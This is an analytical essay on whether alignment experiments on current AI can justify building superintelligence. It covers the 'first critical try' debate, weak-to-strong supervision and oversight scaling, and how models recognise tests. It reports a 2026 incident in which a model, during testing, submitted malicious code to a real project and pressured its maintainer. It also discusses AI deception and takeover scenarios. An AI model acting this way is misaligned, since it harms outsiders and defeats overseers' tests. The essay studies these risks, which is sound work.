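Structured expert judgement tries to measure this overconfidence and allow for it. In a widely used version, the Classical Model, experts give ranges for the quantity of interest and for other quantities in their field whose values the analysts already know. Analysts then give more weight to experts whose ranges for the known quantities were accurate and narrow. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, reviewed 33 applications and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, and that the weighted combinations did better. In *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types*, a study of three African countries, no individual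 expert was accurate, but the weighted combination was accurate in each country.

Part of this success comes from using the same questions to choose the weights and to judge the result. A fairer test sets the weights with some of the questions and checks them on the rest. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reports that, in this test, the weighted combinations were less statistically accurate than a simple average of the experts. But their ranges were narrower, so they still usually did better on a score that rewards both accuracy and narrow ranges.

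The method also raises the problem of relevance again, because it assumes that experts who do well on the known questions will do well on the unknown one. Analysts could score biologists on their predictions of how many spores survive heating in a laboratory. But a biologist who predicts this accurately may still have little idea whether the surviving spores would grow on Mars.

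## The argument that superintelligence allows no second try

Alignment researchers who study today's AI to learn about superintelligence have the same problem as that biologist. They want to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, but nobody knows how far their findings will apply to much more capable systems. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that people will have no chance to correct a mistake about this. An online supplement to the book, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, sets out the argument's four premises.

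1. Developers can safely test alignment methods only on AI that could not overpower humanity, because a failed test must leave people alive to learn from it.
2. The methods must later work on AI that could overpower humanity.
3. Having that power changes the conditions in ways that matter. In particular, the AI can now see taking over as a real option.
4. If alignment fails at that point, everyone dies and nobody can try again.

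Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that researchers should not advance AI further and that governments should not let them. The two accept that engineers sometimes succeed on a first attempt, but only with strong predictive theories, which they think AI researchers lack.

*AGI Ruin* (2022), an earlier list of arguments by Yudkowsky, calls this getting alignment right on the "first critical try". Yudkowsky thinks people could solve the problem with a century of unlimited retries. He gives the example of neural networks, which researchers built for decades with a complicated, fragile function called the sigmoid before finding that a much simpler one, max(*x*, 0), works far better. He expects alignment researchers to have only the equivalent of the sigmoid when they make their one attempt.

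Having only one try does not by itself make failure likely. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that a sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, because someone killed by poison cannot learn from the mistake. People drink anyway because poison is so improbable. In a comment on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Byrnes adds that both sides in a war get only one try, and one of them often succeeds. The danger therefore depends mainly on how much conditions change and how well people understand the change.

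### What an AI without power can reveal

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to choosing a dictator. Someone who wants to know whether a colleague, Bob, would abuse power over a country could first make him mock dictator of a town. But the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up or deny him the job. A mock dictator cannot order the army to intimidate parliament, so the trial does not show whether Bob would do so as a real one.

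Such a trial may reveal little. Suppose, for illustration, that Bob is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, and that an honest Bob always behaves well.

| Chance that a dishonest Bob behaves well in the trial | Chance that Bob is honest after a clean trial |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 95% | 51% |

The trial is good evidence of Bob's honesty if a dishonest Bob would easily give himself away. But it provides almost no evidence if he understands what the trial is for, and repeating it may not help because he has the same reason to behave every time.

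Researchers could test a weaker AI by trying to convince it that it has a chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that can be fooled by a fake weapon differs from one that has built a real weapon and understands it in detail. Researchers could also try to predict from the AI's internal states what it would do with real power, but that prediction would rely on an untested theory of how minds change as they become more capable or design their own successors.

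An AI may also change without planning to deceive anyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in the discussion of *Irretrievability* that large numbers of AIs working together would encounter ideas and arguments that no test had included. He compares this to running a car for a day in a workshop and then driving it for ten years in Texas dust and Canadian snow.

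Yudkowsky and Soares use Newtonian mechanics as an example of a theory that fails in a new regime despite extensive evidence for it. They imagine that aliens offer people great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery at close to the speed of light, but will destroy the Earth if the delivery fails. Scientists who had just discovered Newton's laws would have superb evidence for them, but a regulator would have to refuse permission for the trip because of small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

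The error grows with speed. At DART's 6 km per second, an object's true momentum exceeds Newton's value by about two parts in ten billion. At a tenth of the speed of light it is 0.5%, and at half the speed of light it is 15%. If physicists could have sent faster and faster probes first, they would have noticed the error while it was still small. Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares expect that AI developers will be able to proceed in similar steps.

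### Gradual progress and many small trials

Boaz Barak (2025), in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, objects that the book divides a continuous process into two parts. Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, expects AI to pass human level in different skills at different times, while people use AI to strengthen their own defences. He expects failures to grow from privacy leaks to serious accidents well before any AI could kill everyone. His version of the dictator story has many generations of Bob, who start as interns and later run teams, towns and provinces. For the disaster to come as a surprise, every Bob would have to hide his intentions perfectly while making mistakes in the rest of his work. Barak thinks people are more likely to have many chances and miss them all than to have only one.

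Yudkowsky answered that even if the path from survivable failures to fatal ones is continuous, people still have to generalise from one to the other. *Irretrievability* develops this reply with the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 against a German invasion. French commanders calculated that an army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would leave time to bring up troops. In 1940 the Germans got through fast enough to defeat France.

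The essay imagines a French official who argues that the war is not a one-shot problem, because soldiers will fight many battles and the invaders will cross the border one battalion at a time. Both reasons are true, but France could not watch the first battalion leave the forest and then rebuild the line, so everything it tried amounted to one attempt at surviving the war.

This shows that gradual change is not enough for safety, but not that it is useless. In another comparison, Byrnes says that if a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, first exploding one with a tenth of its yield and then one with a fifth does not help. That is true if physicists learn only that the air did not burn. But if they also measure the temperature and the escaping radiation, the smaller bombs could expose an error in their calculations. The Parker Solar Probe's gradual approach to the Sun helped for the same reason.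 Earlier steps make later ones safer if they produce measurements that would reveal the coming failure, and if people have time to act on them.

An AI that hides its goals could spoil those measurements. A commenter on Barak's review supposes that AIs can reliably hide bad intentions above some level of capability, *X*, but can take over only above a much higher level, *Y*. Researchers could then study bad intentions only in AIs below *X*, and would have to rely on those findings for AIs between *X* and *Y*. The AIs they caught might also be a poor guide to the others, because they were easier to catch. Barak answers that the tendency to act covertly would also grow gradually, so researchers would see it early. That seems plausible for the first such AIs, but a company that trains away the covert behavior it detects may be left with AIs that are better at hiding it.

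### A disagreement about degree

Yudkowsky's best-known critics accept more of the argument than the tone of the dispute suggests. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano agrees that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that a catastrophe could look like an abrupt coup. But he thinks developers can learn about alignment from earlier experiments and failures, and he accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the need to succeed on the first critical try with an inability to learn beforehand. Yudkowsky rejects that reading. He had already written in his 2022 list that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, and one of his defenders says the issue is whether they can learn *enough*.

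Christiano's main technical point is that developers can keep training and correcting an AI as its abilities increase, rather than making one drastic jump from low to high intelligence. He also thinks researchers can study deception in advance. But he concedes that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure will not force them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions to handle without adding much to the scientific difficulty.

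Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood Research, argues that the conditions might not change in relevant ways, according to a commenter on *Irretrievability*. Yudkowsky considers the change far greater than the one between NASA's test chambers and space, though he has no measurement of either. Shlegeris is right that not every difference is relevant, but the ability to take over is unusually relevant to whether an AI would do so.

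Kokotajlo separates the two words in "first critical". A try is *critical* if failure would be unacceptable. How far it counts as a *first* try is a matter of degree. The first rocket to reach orbit is close to one extreme, and the eleventh flight of a space capsule identical to ten successful ones is close to the other. Kokotajlo expects several tries near the dangerous end, because each generation of AI will help to build the next. If each try has a chance *p* of failing, and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *k* tries is

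1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Chance of failure per try | One try | Two tries | Five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 33% | 56% | 87% |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 19% | 41% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

Kokotajlo would guess that a single try by a typically over-optimistic team has about a one in three chance of failure. After accounting for further tries, poor understanding, secrecy and competition between companies, he puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if the companies race ahead as planned. These figures are judgements, and the assumption that each generation fails or succeeds independently may be wrong. If all generations share the same flaw or the same sound method, they will tend to fail or succeed together, which lowers the total risk for a given risk per generation.

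In the discussion of *Irretrievability*, Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, similarly describes some risk of irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of capability. But he thinks that work on weaker AI can substantially reduce the overall risk. He expects preparation to move people from the top row of the table towards the bottom one. Marks and Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, call this a quantitative disagreement and say that Yudkowsky's historical examples cannot settle it. They are right, since the Maginot Line does not show how much less effective an alignment method becomes from one generation of AI to the next.

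Other evidence could help to settle it.

- Researchers could predict how well a method will work on a stronger model before anyone trains that model. A series of correct predictions would support the critics, and repeated surprises would support Yudkowsky.
- They could record whether deceptive behaviour appears while models are still bad at it, as Marks and Christiano expect, or only once models can hide it.
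- They could train some models to conceal a goal and see whether colleagues who do not know the goal can find it.
- They could check whether present methods fully solve present problems. A commenter on Barak's review would be more hopeful if models almost never lied in their written reasoning or deleted a user's code, or if researchers could completely explain GPT-2 Small, a simple language model from 2019.

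Even excellent results would still require some extrapolation, because none of these tests involves an AI that can take over. But they would show how quickly methods become less effective as models improve, which both sides now mostly have to guess.

### Help from earlier AI

The critics also hope that earlier AI will improve the odds before superintelligence arrives. Shlegeris (2025), in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, finds it plausible that superintelligence built with current techniques in today's world would kill everyone. But it may arrive in a world that has had powerful AI for years, and where researchers have often seen AIs do harmful things nobody intended. Shlegeris faults the book for hardly discussing why these differences would not matter.

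Christiano expects that AI able to double the pace of AI research will also greatly speed up alignment research. He also thinks people can check an AI's proposals more easily than they could come up with them. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), likewise describes a route to alignment that relies heavily on automated research.

A commenter on Shlegeris's review compares this plan to going from alchemy to a successful first Moon landing in about three years, which may exaggerate how little researchers know. A more specific difficulty is that AI can most easily improve at tasks whose results someone can check, such as making a program faster. Nobody can fully verify an alignment method for superintelligence before using it, so AI could speed up the work that creates the danger more than the work that reduces it.

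Companies would also have to act on what the AI finds. Kokotajlo reports that in several of his group's war games, the AIs told company chiefs that they needed more time because they could not reliably align the next generation of AIs. The chiefs told them to continue because competitors would not wait. War games are weak evidence about real decisions, but these show how a company could ignore good advice from an earlier AI. Greenblatt thinks most of the problem is handing safety work over to AIs that will do it well. That handover could itself be a critical try.

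### Engineering without a specification

Spacecraft engineers try to make a first attempt succeed by starting from an exact statement of what the device must do. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has urged alignment researchers to do the same by writing hundreds of pages on how an AI should behave in different applications and how much error is acceptable. Byrnes wrote *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* partly in reply to him.

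Byrnes argues that nobody can write such a specification for an AI as capable as the best people. Suppose the AI had to build a company the way Jeff Bezos built Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud-computing business, because the idea did not exist. The AI would be valuable because it could work out what to do when its owners could not.

One answer is to specify only what the AI must *not* do, such as breaking the law. Byrnes objects that a clever AI will find loopholes if it obeys only the letter of the rules, and that if it obeys their spirit, the single rule "Don't do bad things" would do as well as 300 pages. Either way, he argues, engineers still need a deep understanding of why the AI will obey. He is right that a longer list does not produce obedience, but testers can still use a list to decide what to look for. Similarly, the FAA's definition of a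 catastrophic failure establishes what an aircraft manufacturer must show, even though it does not make the aircraft safe.

Commenters on Byrnes's essay suggest narrower claims. One proposes showing that a single response from a language model resists certain attacks 99.99% of the time. Another recommends the methods of Nancy Leveson, who also worked on the experiment with 27 versions of one program. Engineers using her methods start with the outcome they want to prevent and the conditions that allow it. If lightning would destroy a device, for example, they specify that it must never be outside in a thunderstorm.

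Byrnes compares the first proposal to testing a car on a dry indoor track. The car may be 99.99% reliable there and still fail in cold rain, and after years of work, users could still trick every language model into breaking its rules. The objection is weaker for claims about what an AI cannot do. Carlsmith expects early safety arguments to rely on such claims, for example that an AI could not cause some harm even if it tried. Engineers can test this by specifying the harm and having skilled people try to cause it with the AI's help. But such claims stop holding as the AI improves, and they cannot apply to an AI that is able to overpower humanity.

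Redundancy might allow a less demanding specification. Another commenter notes that a data centre would run many AIs, so engineers could build a reliable system from AIs that each behave well 99.9% of the time. But if the AIs are copies of the same model, they share its flaws, so a common-cause failure could make many of them fail together, as can happen with a reactor's backup pumps.

Byrnes considers engineering standards the minimum for a task that must succeed the first time. He thinks the specification would have to describe the AI's motives instead of its actions, and he does not know how to write such a specification.

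### Whether a failure would be final

The premise that nobody could undo a failure depends on how much power AI has when it fails. Carlsmith ties the first critical try to the moment when AI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", which roughly means that it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. He distinguishes four ways AI could gain this advantage.

| Who could take over | How people might prevent it |
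|---|---|
| One AI acting alone | Keep the rest of the world strong compared with any single AI |
| Several AIs acting together | Limit their ability to coordinate, and rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs |
| Many AIs seizing power separately within a short time | Hardest to prevent, since blocking communication is not enough |
| Many AIs seizing power separately over a long time | Notice and correct each case before the next |

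Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI ever has the power to take over. But people may need some superintelligent AIs to defend against others, and the defenders could then take over together. Even AIs that do not communicate may act at the same time, because a war or disaster could give them all an opportunity. Yudkowsky adds that a plan for AIs to police each other does not create a second try, because people cannot start again if the whole plan fails.

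Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes safeguards for early advanced AI that would let developers catch and correct a misaligned model even if they cannot solve alignment in general. These safeguards could make many failures survivable. As with Viking 1, though, they work only while developers can still make corrections, and a misaligned AI might deliberately remove that ability.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer another challenge in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. But they argue that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. This mainly weakens the premise that a failure cannot be undone. If AI gains control of companies,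 infrastructure and weapons only as fast as organisations hand it over, people will have longer to notice a failure and withdraw that control. The three researchers also call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

Their argument is much weaker against the premise that power changes the conditions, since an AI with hidden goals could behave well throughout a slow hand-over. It also assumes that AI needs the cooperation of organisations. *AGI Ruin* describes an AI that breaks into computers and uses them to build something smarter, or pays an unsuspecting person to assemble a dangerous technology. Slow adoption gives little protection if such shortcuts work, but if they mostly fail, people could survive the early attempts and be warned by them.

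## What experiments on weaker AI systems can show

Alignment researchers look for warning signs in current AI models because a failed takeover would be a very late warning. They use these models much as engineers used the small LOFT reactor, but the LOFT team had computer codes for applying its results to a full-size plant. AI developers have reliable rules for some quantities, such as how much better a larger model will predict the next word of a text, but nobody has a comparable rule for honesty or for staying within the limits of a task.

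Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* compares safety research on weaker AI systems to developing human medicines by experimenting only on mice. When the essay appeared, models were too weak to show the deception and manipulation that researchers most wanted to study. Models in 2026 sometimes show both, which makes them better test subjects than the essay predicted, though they are still not superintelligent.

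### Why failures prove more than successes

Suppose a company claims that its training method always keeps models within the limits of their task. One clear violation refutes the claim, even if the model is small. A thousand runs without a violation support the claim only for that model in those conditions, and by the rule of three, the violation rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The runs support a claim about a much stronger model only if researchers know how the rate changes with capability.

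A good trend is not enough to predict how later models will behave. In an invented example, violations have halved with each generation of a model, and two theories explain the data. The rate may keep halving, or it may halve only until models become able to pursue goals of their own, which happens after generation 6.

| Generation | Measured rate | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|---|
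| 1 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 8 | Not yet built | 0.06% | 60% |

Both theories predict the four measurements equally well, so researchers need some other reason to prefer the first, such as an understanding of why the rate halves.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025), an alignment researcher at Anthropic, judged most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

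Failures also need careful interpretation, because they may come from the test rig, as the AEC argued about Semiscale, or from the model lacking a skill that a stronger model would have. A failure can also refute the claim that a method always works without refuting the claim that it would work with better data.

### Weak teachers and strong students

People who supervise superintelligence would have to judge work that they do not fully understand. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) studied a version of this problem with existing models, using a small one in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superintelligence.

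1. They trained the small model on correct answers and recorded its accuracy, *W*.
2. The small model labelled new examples, making some mistakes. They trained the large model on these labels and recorded its accuracy, *S*.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to find the best it could do, *C*.

The share of the gap that the large model recovered is

(*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

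If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the best possible version of the student 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%. A student that copied its teacher's mistakes exactly would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap when taught by a GPT-2-level model. The share rose to nearly 80% when the researchers rewarded GPT-4 for keeping its own confident answers when they differed from the teacher's. But when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, the student usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap. This was discouraging because developers use such predictions to train chatbots to behave well.

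With a given teacher, larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less on chess puzzles. Someone who had tested only language would have predicted the wrong trend for chess.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explained part of the effect mathematically. For tasks where models predict a number and errors are squared, they proved under certain conditions that

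student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the student's answers differ from the teacher's by 0.10 on the same scale, the student's error is at most 0.20. This bound requires, among other conditions, that the student could reach the correct answer through small adjustments to what it has already learned. That is plausible for grammar, which a large model has already picked up from text. The experiment was meant to help determine whether the condition holds for the goals people want a superintelligence to have.

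Burns and colleagues pointed out two other differences that make their experiment easier than the real problem. Their large model had learned from text by people who could already do the tasks, whereas nobody has written examples of superhuman work. A future model may also be very good at predicting human mistakes, and may learn to repeat them because its supervisors reward that.

Anthropic has since had its model, Claude, look for better ways to use weak models as teachers of stronger ones, in a project mentioned in the company's later paper *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026).

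### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

Weak-to-strong training assumes that the student is not trying to fool its teacher. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite case by having language models play four games in which one player tries to deceive and the other tries to prevent it. In one game, a model hides a flaw in a program and an overseer looks for it.

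They described skill with Elo ratings, as in chess. An overseer whose rating is *d* points lower than its opponent's wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

At *d* = 0 this is 50%, at 400 it is 9% and at 800 it is 1%. The researchers then compared each model's rating in a game with a general measure of its capability. They modelled skill as flat while a system is too weak to play properly, then rising in a straight line, and flat again once the system has mastered the game. An extrapolation needs a known relation of this kind, but one cannot tell from the straight part where the second flat part begins.

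Developers might bridge a large capability gap in steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose, for illustration, that a game favours the overseer by 400 points, so it beats an equal opponent 91% of the time, and that the total gap between the first and last models is also 400 points.

| Steps | Overseer's chance per step | Chance that every step succeeds |
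|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% |
| 8 | 88% | 37% |

Each small step is safer, but more steps mean more chances to fail, so two steps are better here than one or eight. Like the earlier calculation for several critical tries, this one assumes independent failures.

Engels and colleagues calculated how often oversight in steps would succeed in the four games at a gap of 400 points. The rate was 52% in a debate game and between 9% and 14% in the other three. The rates fell further for larger gaps.

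These estimates cover only four games, and a company could combine several kinds of oversight. But the design has an advantage over most alignment tests because the researchers told the stronger player to deceive, so they did not have to find out whether it would do so unprompted. Their results estimate what an overseer could catch if a stronger model tried to deceive it.

### Training that carries over to new situations

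Companies hope that their models will not be hostile in the first place. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested which kinds of training prevent hostile behavior in situations the training did not cover. They put models into fictional dilemmas where an AI could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Most of the experiments used two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

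Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, misconduct fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much text, it fell to about 1%.

A quite different set of examples, in which a person faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice, did as well with one twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misconduct was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act.

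Both kinds of training produced good scores in the fictional dilemmas, but training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, which put the model in other situations. The advice-trained model did better in those audits. A good score was therefore weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere when the model had been trained on similar dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training on a test risky because it removes the symptom that would have revealed the problem.

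In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Encouragingly, the benefit persisted through later training by trial and error, which could have erased it.

Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) at the same company, was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of examples and reported which ones carried over, so they showed that good transfer is possible even if it often fails, as Lindsey wrote.

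Neither account shows that its results would carry over to much stronger models. Kutasov and colleagues had seen improvements in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but they said they had no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. A method's effect may also depend on a model's earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed two models different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment training, and the models adopted different values. A method that worked on one generation may therefore have a different effect on the next.

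*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides more direct evidence about size. Claude developed training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one Claude had used. Reaching a model a thousand times larger would take between four and five further increases of that size. Size is also only a rough guide to capability, and researchers could already measure all ten problems with public tests. The result is encouraging for known faults, but the before-and-after argument is mainly about a motive that appears only when a model has real power.

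### The July 2026 incident

A failure outside the laboratory showed how far a model's behaviour can differ from its training. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it look for a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards against cyber misuse. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the task that affected real people or organisations.

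In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. The incident shows that the model's training did not reliably keep it within its task. It does not show how often the model would go beyond its task in ordinary use, where the safeguards are on and most tasks don't involve hacking.

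The model had called the maintainer a "persona", as if he or she were part of the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether an honest misunderstanding could explain the attack. They replayed the run from just before the attack, with a simulator in place of the internet. Each time, they edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

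After about four such edits, when the researchers asked Mythos 5 separately, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 edits. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 31%.

Asking a model whether an act is wrong is therefore a poor test of whether the model will do it. Six of the seven models in this experiment showed some gap between their answers and their behaviour, but the gap was clear in only three when the question was worded differently. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that alignment training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They also think Mythos 5 reasoned its way to whatever conclusion let it finish the task, because all its clearly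 invalid arguments supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Their evidence for the underlying cause is indirect because they lacked details of the training. Anthropic investigated similar incidents and found no single cause, but reported that biased reasoning had decreased across its production models over time.

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges and tested eight models on them to find out whether the July attack was an isolated case. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason stated in its written reasoning.

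| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
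| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons, so their scores support different predictions about more capable models. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it found no practical way to attack, and a more capable model might find one. OpenAI's later models did attack, in 7% and then 32% of runs. Opus 5.5 mostly objected to the attack itself, and that objection might not disappear as capability increases. The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 also show that misconduct does not always rise with capability.

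### Models that recognise a test

Those newer models may have scored well only because they were better at recognising the test. They suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, and identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not say with confidence that the newer models were better aligned.

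A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and recognises it in a share *a* of the runs. If it misbehaves in a share *r* of the others, the measured rate is

*m* = (1 − *a*) · *r*

For a measured rate of 1%, the rate when the model does not suspect a test would be as follows.

| Share of runs in which the model recognises the test | Misconduct when it does not |
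|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 98% | 50% |

This is the pessimistic reading. A model that mentions it could be in a test may still behave well for other reasons, and the newer models usually wrote that the attack was harmful or outside their task. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are an example of the pessimistic kind. Cold Takes recounts that the company programmed engines to switch on their full emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and that they emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxides on the road. The essay suggests that independent road tests helped expose the fraud. AI testers can copy part of that method by making tests more realistic or monitoring ordinary use, but they can't give a model a real chance to take over.

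A model that suspects it is in a simulation can also look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt, and might act differently on the real internet. But in July, Mythos 5 gave the same excuse about a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating such misconduct as important evidence even when the model calls the situation a simulation.

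Tests can also affect later models, because developers publish their test scenarios and those may end up in future models' training data. Kutasov and colleagues used models that had finished their basic training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so those models could not have learned it. This precaution gets harder to take with each generation, and results from older models are less informative about new ones.

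Researchers may also find it harder to tell when a model suspects it is being tested. They mostly detect this by reading the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A future model might recognise a test without showing it in its written reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team is responding by developing tools to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

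### How quickly models leave the tested range

Even a good experiment describes only the models that existed when researchers ran it. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, shows how quickly models can change. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every puzzle and the best models scored under 1%.

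Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). It scored 100% on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, but that score is not comparable with the scores from March. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up.

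Safety research has trouble keeping up with new model releases. AISI and Anthropic published their full analyses of the July incident on 23 October. When Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the model in the incident was two versions old.

A large jump in a test score does not necessarily mean an equally large jump in ability. Suppose a puzzle has ten steps and a model must get all of them right. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time solves 0.6% of such puzzles. At 80% per step it solves 11%, and at 97% it solves 74%. Accuracy on each step improved steadily, but someone who looked only at finished puzzles would have seen almost no progress and then a sudden jump.

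Harmful acts that take many steps can appear just as abruptly, so testers learn more if they also record the early steps. Järviniemi and colleagues divided the attack into five stages, starting with investigating an outsider as a possible target. All eight models often reached the first stage. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but it sometimes developed and tested an attack. That behavior was a better warning about OpenAI's later models than GPT-5.5's final score of zero.

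## Proofs, limits, analogies and safety cases for superintelligence

Experiments on current models cannot test an AI capable of taking over, so a developer who wants to justify building one also needs other evidence. Mathematical proof is the most ambitious kind, because a valid proof covers cases that nobody has tested.

### Proving that an AI is safe

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose AI systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee. It has three parts.

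- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a reliable upper limit on the probability that it does not.

One of the simpler examples proposed is a machine that makes DNA to order and provably cannot make certain pathogens. The specification would list the forbidden sequences, and the world model would cover the machine's chemistry and electronics. It is much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could use a simpler measure of harm, but a capable AI may find loopholes in it.

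A proof also covers only the model, which may differ from the world. Engineers used formal methods to check part of the software that helped land NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. These checks could rule out certain errors in the program, but not a torn parachute or a faulty transistor. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware.

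They have three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is to include the model's own uncertainty in the guarantee. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a proven property holds for *n* steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^*n*

| Chance of a model error per step | Guarantee over 1,000 steps | Guarantee over 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|
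| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.999% | 99% |

The proof cannot give a value for ε, so someone has to estimate it, and the argument behind that estimate may also be flawed. An AI that looks for gaps in the model would also be more likely to cause errors than chance events would.

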